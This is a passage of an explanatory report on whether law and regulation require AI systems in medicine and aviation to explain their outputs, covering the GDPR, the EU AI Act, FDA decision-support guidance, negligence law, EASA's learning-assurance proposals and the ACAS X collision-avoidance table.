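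Other research suggests that people's existing vocabulary covers only part of what such programs do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers, the first stages of its calculation, represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. An explanation in familiar chess terms might therefore describe the start of the program's calculation better than the part that decides the move.

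The grandmasters' progress shows that experts can probably learn to anticipate some outputs that once surprised them. But the grandmasters still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after training, and chess suits this kind of teaching unusually well because a player can follow AlphaZero's line to see why a move works. A doctor studying a program's surprising diagnoses may wait months to learn whether they were right, and she cannot replay a case with a different treatment.

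## When does the law require an explanation of a single medical decision?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule that medical programs must explain their outputs, although people often claim that the law requires this because doctors must be able to give reasons. Both have narrower rules that require some kind of explanation in certain cases, and most of these can be met with a black-box program. A hospital would have to provide any explanation the law required, even though explanations given after an output help doctors only some of the time.

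| Rule | Who owes what to whom | In which cases | Could a black box comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation using the data owes the patient an explanation of how it reached the result | A program decides alone, with serious effects | Yes, if the organisation can say accurately how the patient's data affected the result |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The developer owes the hospital instructions and a means of oversight | High-risk systems, including most AI medical devices, from August 2028 | Probably |
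| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI owes the affected person an account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | A list of uses that leaves out most diagnosis | Yes |
| US decision-support criteria | The developer shows clinicians the basis for each recommendation | Only if the developer wants to avoid device regulation | Sometimes, and otherwise it can seek authorisation as a device |
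| Consent and negligence | The doctor owes the patient information about risks and alternatives, and reasonable care | All treatment | Yes, with good evidence about its results |

### Decisions made by a program alone

The strongest right to an explanation is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, state their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

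These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In medicine, that is usually a hospital or an insurer, not the company that wrote the program.

The word "solely" excludes most medical AI in use today. If a program marks a shadow on a scan and a radiologist decides whether it is cancer, the radiologist has made the decision. But a hospital can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every output unread. Guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018 call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. A court might reason similarly about a hospital whose doctors almost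 always follow a program's risk score.

Article 22 is stricter about health data. Even where one of the exceptions applies, a controller can use such data for a fully automated decision only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The legal ground hospitals normally rely on, that they need the data to provide care, isn't enough. So before asking how a program reached its decision, a patient might ask whether the hospital could lawfully let it decide.

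### The refused phone contract

The main ruling on what an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) issued in 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

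Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain to CK the logic of its assessment. The agency replied that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had said that its score gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, but the operator had acted on the opposite result. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the law, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. CK challenged that refusal before a Viennese court, which asked the CJEU what she was entitled to know.

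The Viennese court's expert thought she was entitled to information including her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He thought the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

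The CJEU focused on whether she could understand the answer. It held that she has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, because nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. However complex the calculation, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that she can tell which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that, for a profile like hers, a court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

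Under this ruling, giving a patient all 4,456 terms of Caruana's interpretable hospital-readmission model would not satisfy the law, even though the patient would have the model's entire calculation. By contrast, the three-rule arrest model that Rudin describes is short enough to serve as its own explanation.

The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian law that generally refused people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. EU law requires both sides' interests to be weighed in each case, so a country can't fix the result in advance. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs those interests and decides how much the person may see. That decision may still allow the organisation to keep its formula private.

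### An automated medical refusal

The same test would apply to decisions with higher stakes than a phone contract, such as hospital admission. Suppose a European hospital lets a neural network like the one from the 1990s pneumonia project decide whom to admit, with no doctor involved. It admits anyone whose estimated risk of dying is at least 10%. A patient with asthma gets an estimate of 6%, so the hospital sends her home.

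A court would very probably find that the decision significantly affects the patient. If she has given explicit consent, or a suitable law authorizes the decision, it may be lawful, and she can ask for an explanation. The hospital would have to tell her that the network estimated her risk of death, which of her records it used and how these led to a refusal, and a file of the network's parameters would not be an acceptable answer.

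Staff could find a better explanation without understanding the network by rerunning it with one item in her record changed at a time. If removing the asthma raised her estimate to 12%, they could tell her that she would have been admitted if she didn't have asthma. This counterfactual explanation is short and true of the network itself. It also gives her a good reason to contest the decision, since any doctor would see that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

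The hospital might not give her that explanation. It could say, just as truthfully, that the network would have admitted her if she had been 15 years older, and she would have little reason to object. The CJEU referred to "the extent to which a variation" in the data would have changed the result, which suggests that one convenient example is not enough, but it left the details to national courts.

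A hospital that relies on a method such as LIME has a weaker legal case, because it must describe the procedure it actually applied. If LIME's simpler model gave a different result from the network for this patient, she could argue that the hospital had explained the wrong model.

The patient also gets the explanation only after the decision, and only if she asks. Separate GDPR provisions require the hospital to tell patients beforehand that it makes automated decisions and to describe the logic in general terms. But a description such as "a program estimates your risk from your records" would not help anyone predict a particular refusal.

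### What AI developers owe hospitals in the EU

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, has its own rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Most medical AI falls into this class as a product, under Article 6(1). That article covers any AI system that is, or is a safety component of, a product that is regulated by a law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment before sale. Annex I includes the EU's medical device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* says that the question of whether devices fall under both laws has been settled since May 2026. (IVDs are in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.) Other systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III.

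Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover matters such as its accuracy, its known risks and the groups of people on whom it performs differently. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", which implies that a system without that ability can still be sold.

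Under Article 14, a developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Those people must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

A black box with thorough instructions could probably meet both articles. A hospital would know which patients the system performs well on and could tell its doctors to disregard the output for other patients. Neither article gives the patient anything directly, since the developer owes these duties to the hospital.

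### Which patients can use Article 86?

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a person can ask an organisation for an explanation of a decision it based on a high-risk AI system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

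Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the program to have decided alone, so a doctor's involvement doesn't remove the right. But it requires less explanation. A hospital could comply by saying that a program rated a patient as low priority, that a nurse gave this rating more weight than the patient's description of his pain, and that he therefore waited. It would not have to explain why the program gave the low rating, which it couldn't do if the program were a black box.

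The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. A program that reads scans is normally high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so Article 86 doesn't cover it. In most cases, therefore, the AI Act does not entitle patients to an explanation of an AI diagnosis.

Annex III does cover some decisions about health care, however. The copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, the dispatch of emergency services, and emergency patient triage, which means deciding whom to treat first. The SpringLex copy also lists systems that decide whether people are eligible for essential public services, "including healthcare services". A triage program could be both a medical device and a listed use, in which case Article 86 should apply.

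The boundary can produce odd results. The European Commission gives the example of a program that public authorities use to send out invitations for screening such as mammograms. If the program also evaluates who is eligible, it is high-risk under Annex III, and a woman who isn't invited because it classified her as ineligible could ask for an explanation under Article 86. If a different program reads another woman's mammogram and misses her cancer, Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation, although the mistake may have harmed her far more.

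A patient might have a right to an explanation under the GDPR if no human read her scan. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The AlgoSoc commentary on Article 86 interprets this as giving the GDPR priority. On that reading, Article 86 matters mainly where a person made the final decision with a program's help.

### New dates after the 2026 Omnibus

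In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products under Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Developers of AI medical devices therefore have an extra year before they must comply with Articles 13 and 14.

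The Commission may also narrow those duties before they take effect. Steptoe explains that the Omnibus allows it to limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, where a product law such as the one on medical devices already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. It cannot limit Article 86 in this way.

MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade body, had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone, according to its statement *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The negotiations produced an exemption for industrial AI but not for medical devices.

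The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* (ai-act-law.eu) reproduces the amended timetable, which delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them is in Chapter III, Section 1. A patient who asked for an explanation in late 2026 could argue that Article 86 is in force, and the hospital could answer that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. The hospital's reading fits better with a reform meant to give organisations more time, but the text is ambiguous.

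### American decision-support software

American federal law gives patients no general right to an explanation of an automated medical decision. The nearest parallel is the rule that an employer's health plan must give specific reasons when it refuses a claim, whether a person or a program made the decision. If the plan refuses because a treatment isn't medically necessary, it must also explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so on request. A score from an opaque model, given without reasons, would probably not meet these requirements.

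For medical software, reasons matter in a different way: they can help a developer avoid regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

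1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

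The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring case-by-case explanation, but it only decides whether the exemption applies. Software that fails it is a device that the FDA can regulate, but it is not illegal. A program that explains its outputs is also not exempt if it fails another criterion. A model that reads X-rays fails the first one no matter how well people can follow its calculation, and software that advises patients rather than professionals fails the third.

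The FDA illustrates the fourth criterion with software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks the approved drugs for a patient's cancer. This software can avoid regulation if it provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out those that best match the patient. The FDA also describes software that ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but is a device because it doesn't supply the full reports or identify the closest matches. The two programs could use the same ranking method and still differ in legal status because of what the doctor can check.

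A further example looks more like a typical machine-learning product. The software analyzes a patient's records, including the written report on the patient's latest mammogram, and suggests follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and publishes summary results. The FDA still treats it as a device because the doctor can't tell exactly which information it uses, whether the results apply to her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. She can't judge whether the results apply because she has no details of the data, such as whether the developer kept the test cases separate from the training cases.

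A developer could fix the first two problems without making the model interpretable, since they concern documents rather than the calculation. The last is harder to fix because the FDA recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, and a black box would need an accurate post hoc explanation to do this. Some black boxes might qualify, since the guidance lists AI among the approaches that software may use and doesn't say that a doctor must be able to follow the computation. The guidance also isn't binding, and a developer may enable independent review in some other way.

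### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the earlier version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions without a clear basis in the statute. The four criteria didn't change, as FDA staff stressed in a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental.

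The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third criterion, because it directs the doctor's judgement. But the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. For example, a program could recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. According to the National Law Review, the FDA doesn't say in the guidance how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

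This policy doesn't exempt opaque software. A program that recommends one antibiotic must still meet the fourth criterion, which requires it to show the doctor the basis for its choice.

Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. The FDA now considers urgency only under the fourth, and its correction of 29 January removed leftover wording that contradicted this. The FDA reasons that a doctor who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Automation bias also increases under time pressure, so the doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act because the program didn't prompt her.

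Moving the test makes little difference to whether urgent software is a device, since software must meet all four criteria to avoid being one. But it does affect the new policy on single recommendations, which covers only software that meets every criterion except the third. Urgent software now fails the fourth, so the policy doesn't cover it. In the FDA's example, the agency would not enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

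An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device for the same reason. Even a perfect explanation wouldn't change this if nobody had time to read it. The guidance gives many examples of urgent software but no general time limit, so a developer whose program predicts events over the next week can't be sure how the FDA would treat it.

### Authorising a program that diagnoses alone

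The FDA mostly asks for evidence about a device's results, and the amount depends on the device's risk. The developer of a moderate-risk device can usually show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing similar exists, the FDA can create a new category and set conditions for it. The riskiest devices need full approval.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the new-category route. The program looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first authorised device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and the program reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should return in a year. The program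 can also report that the photographs aren't good enough.

None of these results comes with reasons for the individual case. The program's workings are partly understandable, because its developers built it around separate detectors for signs that eye specialists recognise, such as small haemorrhages. But the FDA authorised it because of its performance in a trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites and compared the program's results with those of an expert reading centre. The program correctly identified about 87% of people with the disease and about 90% of people without it, above the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% that the developers had set in advance.

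The FDA's conditions for this kind of software also include a hazard analysis, a description of the algorithm, training for the people who take the photographs, and tests of whether that training works. The labelling limits the program to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent vision loss, and it requires a particular camera. These limits help a doctor tell whether her next patient resembles those in the trial, even though she can't predict what the program will report.

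The results also let her explain what a report means. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at a clinic have the disease. With the trial's approximate figures, the program would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer 90 of the 900 patients without the disease. About half of the people it refers would have the disease, as would about 1.6% of those it clears. These figures depend on how common the disease is at the clinic, so a doctor whose patients are much healthier or sicker would need to recalculate them.

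If a European clinic relied on such a program alone, a patient whose disease it had missed might be able to invoke the GDPR. She would have to persuade a court that telling her to come back in a year was a decision that significantly affected her. If she succeeded, the clinic would have to explain the decision to her, which an American clinic using the same program would not have to do.

### What a doctor must be able to tell a patient

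Whatever the developer has done, doctors need the patient's informed consent before treatment. The main case in the United Kingdom is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. A doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes that her baby's shoulders had a 9–10% risk of becoming stuck during a vaginal birth. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Many American states have a similar test, while others base the duty on what doctors customarily disclose.

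The mother in *Montgomery* lacked a fact about likely outcomes. She didn't need an account of how her doctor's mind worked, and the law doesn't require one, so a doctor who follows an opaque recommendation can often obtain valid consent. The doctor might say, "The program recommends a biopsy. In its trial, about half of the people it flagged turned out to have cancer. I don't know what in your scan led to the recommendation, and I can't see anything suspicious myself. The biopsy has a small risk of bleeding, and the alternative is to scan you again in three months."

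It is less certain whether the doctor must mention the program at all. Doctors don't normally list every source behind their advice. But if the program's output is the only reason for the biopsy, a reasonable patient would probably want to know that, and a court could treat it as material.

A more serious problem arises if the program recommends a treatment, such as an operation, without giving a diagnosis or an estimate of the benefit. The doctor could describe the risks of surgery but not what the patient would gain from it or how the alternatives compare. She would need to know the patient's likely outcome with and without the operation, which an explanation of the program's calculation wouldn't give her.

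If the patient comes to harm, a court may also have to decide whether the doctor was negligent. Under the English *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that judges can reject such an opinion if it doesn't stand up to logical analysis. American courts likewise compare a doctor's conduct with that of a reasonable doctor, though the details vary by state.

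These tests concern the doctor's conduct, so she may have a good defence even if nobody can explain the output. Her defence would be stronger if a regulator had authorised the program, the patient was within its operating envelope, other specialists used it in the same way and nothing about the case suggested an error. Hatherley and colleagues recommend a similar kind of justification, which draws on a program's record as well as its explanations.

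The defence is much weaker if the program's advice conflicts with accepted practice. If a doctor sends home a pneumonia patient with asthma because a black-box program rated him low-risk, and the patient dies, other doctors would testify that they would have admitted him. The doctor could reply that the program is more accurate than doctors overall, but the court would want to know why she trusted it about a patient for whom textbooks advise caution. If she had no reason specific to his case, she would need strong evidence that the program performs well on patients with asthma.

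A doctor currently runs less legal risk by rejecting a program's unusual recommendation and following the guidelines than by following the recommendation, because accepted practice supports her decision even if the program turns out to have been right. This protection will last only as long as the guidelines stay the same. If responsible specialists come to rely on a program for a particular diagnosis, a doctor who ignores its output may have to give reasons for doing so.

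## What does aviation law require of a system that learned its behaviour?

Aviation regulators approve equipment on evidence that the developer collects before anyone relies on it, much as the FDA did with the eye-screening program. The rules for large aircraft in Europe and the United States require evidence about the design, clear information for the crew, and recordings that investigators can use after an accident. They don't require an explanation of each output. For a system that learned its behaviour, the evidence about the design is the hardest to provide, because the standard method links every piece of software to a written requirement and nobody writes down the requirements that a trained network follows.

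### How regulators approve airborne software

Engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed or misled the crew. The worst effect determines how improbable the failure must be and how rigorously the developer must work on any software behind the function.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
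| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from rough arithmetic. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That suggested a target of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left each with a limit of one per billion flight hours.

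Nobody can demonstrate such a low rate by flight testing. Engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the world's jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so the test would take all those jets about 40 years.

Regulators therefore don't ask for a failure probability for software. They accept evidence that the developer followed DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American standards body RTCA. Its central idea is a chain of links:

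1. The developer writes down what the software must do.
2. Engineers break this into requirements so detailed that a programmer can write code directly from them.
3. They link every piece of code to a requirement, and remove or justify any code that serves none.
4. They write tests from the requirements and check that these tests exercise all the code.

The last step is strictest at Level A. Suppose a warning must sound if the wheels are up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. Testers must show that each condition can change the result on its own. They need one test with both conditions true, one with the wheels down below 500 feet, and one with the wheels up above 500 feet. This is one of 71 objectives at Level A, compared with 26 in total at Level D.

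The chain also lets an engineer with enough time predict the software's outputs. The engineer can work out from the requirements what the software should do in a given case, and the tests are evidence that it does so.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Suppose a developer wants a camera system that finds the runway during landing. It is easy to write the top-level requirement that the system locate the runway's edges to within a certain distance. But no engineer can break that requirement down into rules about the brightness of particular pixels, so the developer trains a network instead. The network's code only multiplies and adds numbers, and with different weights the same code could recognise cats. The weights produced by training make it a runway detector, and nobody can link any single weight to a requirement.

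Checking that the tests run all the code also becomes pointless, because processing one photograph runs nearly every line of the network's code. A developer could report near-complete coverage after a single test and still know almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph.

Repeatability is a smaller obstacle, because developers can make a trained network deterministic.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill the gap with what it calls learning assurance. Issue 02 of its main document, a Concept Paper on machine learning, appeared in March 2024. Developers would have to show that their data are correct and represent the conditions in which the system will work, that the model performs adequately on data it hasn't seen, and that small disturbances don't disrupt it. They would also have to define an operational design domain, EASA's version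 of an operating envelope, and build the system to detect when its inputs fall outside that domain.

This evidence is easy to get wrong. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes a problem NASA had with networks that classify single video frames. Frames a moment apart look almost the same, so if some go into the training set and their neighbours into the test set, the network is tested on near-copies of its training data and its score is much too high. NASA's researchers therefore put whole blocks of video into one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

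A draft of EASA's first Concept Paper, quoted in Brat's 2021 slides, listed "lack of predictability and explainability" among the challenges. The corresponding item in Issue 02 is about coping with the limits of human comprehension. The change suggests that EASA expects part of the difficulty to remain. EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the black box far enough and would then have to reduce the remaining risk in some other way.

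For now, EASA limits the possible harm by keeping learned components out of the most critical functions, however well they perform. It won't accept a component trained on labelled examples if the component's software has to meet Level A or B. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only Level D. EASA says it will revisit these limits as experience grows.

### Who needs an explanation?

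EASA's demands for explanation depend on how much authority the system has. The Concept Paper sets out these levels:

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | Explanation for the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps people gather and analyse information | A better display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| 1B | Helps people choose what to do | Suggesting the best diversion | Enough to use the suggestion in a decision |
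| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks under a person's oversight | Setting up the aircraft for landing | Feedback on its decisions and actions |
| 2B | Works flexibly with a person towards a shared goal | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |

At Level 3, the system makes and carries out decisions with a person monitoring remotely, or with nobody involved. Issue 02 defers guidance on this level.

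EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The definition is broad enough to cover both a certification engineer, who can spend months on a model, and a pilot, who may have to act within seconds. EASA expects designers to balance what the pilot needs to know against the effort of taking it in.

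Developers and certification authorities need the most detailed explanations. They have to understand how inputs affect outputs, look for leftover bias and check for unintended behaviour. An explanation can cover the whole model or a single output, and the developer chooses the method. EASA mentions heat maps and local approximations as options. Both methods have the weaknesses that Rudin, and Babic and colleagues, describe in medicine.

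EASA would have developers record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs, and its interactions with the crew, in the period before an accident. On an aircraft, the data would have to be on a memory device that can survive a crash. With the recording and a frozen copy of the network, investigators could replay the flight and see what the system did. They still might not learn why it did it, but they could look for a counterfactual explanation.

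Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can use while working. EASA says one purpose of explaining a system to them is to help them anticipate its behaviour. EASA would also require the system to report a confidence level for its output and detect when that level falls below a set threshold. As the Princeton results for language-model agents showed, a confidence level helps only if it separates right outputs from wrong ones.

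None of this is binding. EASA says the Concept Paper is not definitive or detailed guidance, but the agency may refer to it when negotiating the approval of a particular product.

The binding rules for large aeroplanes come closer to requiring predictability than to requiring explanation. The European rule on cockpit equipment, CS 25.1302, and its American counterpart require that equipment behaviour that matters to the crew's work be "predictable and unambiguous", and that the crew be able to intervene. EASA considers the European rule a valid starting point for Level 1 systems.

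Airliners already carry a collision-avoidance system that calls out "Climb, climb" without giving a reason. Pilots don't know in advance which call will come, but they know the short list of possible calls, what each one means and how to respond. So "predictable" can't mean that pilots must be able to name the next output. A learned system with a few clear outputs could perhaps meet the same standard, but this would be harder for one that could do almost anything.

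The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical systems if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants AI to meet the same certification standards as any other equipment. The second demand is easier to defend, because existing standards are based on evidence. A ban on every black box would exclude a learned system even if someone found evidence for it as strong as the evidence for ordinary software.

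### Proposals that are not yet rules

EASA began to turn its guidance into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it published on 10 November 2025 for three months of public comment. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways to comply with them.

The EU's AI Act treats aviation differently from medicine. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain aviation rules. Those requirements include transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14), but not an affected person's right to an explanation (Article 86).

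EASA told Halldale that its framework initially limits how critical an AI system can be, and that it doesn't allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Developers can retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version as a controlled change. The ban on learning in service protects predictability, because a record of safe flights is much weaker evidence about a system that has changed since.

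The notice wouldn't by itself change the rules for aircraft, crews or air traffic control. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. According to EASA's statement to Halldale, that notice will connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from airworthiness to ground handling.

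The first notice was still a proposal in September 2026. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators that month lists the notice among recent work and mentions no second notice. It also lists a draft of the Concept Paper's third version, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

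In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA plans to work within existing rules, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap is not a regulation, so it doesn't create a duty to explain outputs.

Both regulators are counting on a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, from two industry bodies, SAE International in America and EUROCAE in Europe. It is meant to do for trained models what DO-178C does for ordinary code. EASA described the standard as work in progress in the 2024 Concept Paper, and the agenda for its August 2025 conference still included a talk about the working group (EASA, 2025). EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no finished version. Without one, developers have to agree with the regulator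 on what evidence is sufficient for each project.

### From hand-written rules to a computed table

In collision avoidance, regulators have already accepted behaviour that no engineer wrote line by line. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, as a last defence when air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The system first warns the crew about nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which recommends a vertical manoeuvre.

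TCAS II follows hand-written rules. In the simplified account by Katz and colleagues, it extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and checks whether they will come too close too soon. If so, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. In their example, the aircraft need 400 feet. "Do not climb" gives too little and descending at 2,500 feet a minute gives more than necessary, so the system advises descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

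The rules in TCAS are readable individually but hard to manage together. Katz and colleagues say that any change to them can have far-reaching, hard-to-predict effects on collision risk and alerts. An engineer can therefore explain a single TCAS advisory but may be unable to predict the effects of a small correction to the rules.

The straight-line assumption can also fail. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected this and reversed its advice to the other crew. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

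The FAA paid for a different approach, called ACAS X. Its designers describe how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and how bad each result would be, instead of writing rules for each situation. A computer then works out the best advice for every situation and stores it in a table. The version for airliners is ACAS Xa. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) lists others for large drones (ACAS Xu), small drones (ACAS sXu), and helicopters and air taxis (ACAS Xr).

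### How the computer fills in the table

To give vertical advice, ACAS X describes a situation using five quantities: the height difference between the aircraft, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are close horizontally, and the previous advisory. It divides the possible combinations into as many as 10 million separate states.

The computation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. An invented example with three heights and two steps shows how it works. A collision adds 1,000 penalty points, and each step on which the system advises the pilot adds 1. Without advice, the aircraft has an 80% chance of staying at its height, a 10% chance of drifting up one height and a 10% chance of drifting down one. With advice to climb, it has an 80% chance of rising one height and otherwise stays where it is.

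| Height above the other aircraft | One step left: no advice | One step left: climb | Two steps left: no advice | Two steps left: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One box | 100 | 1 | 20.9 | 1.2 |
| Same height | 800 | 201 | 161 | 42 |

With one step left and both aircraft at the same height, staying silent leaves an 80% chance of a collision, which costs 1,000, so the expected cost is 800. Advising a climb costs 1 and leaves a 20% chance of a collision, so the expected cost is 201. Advising a descent costs the same here. The computer keeps the lowest expected cost for each height: 0, 1 and 201.

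It then uses those costs to calculate the costs for the earlier step. At the same height with two steps left, a climb has a cost of 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 201 = 42. An early climb has a lower cost than a late one because the system can try again if the first climb fails. From two boxes up, silence has a cost of only 0.1, so the system doesn't disturb the pilot.

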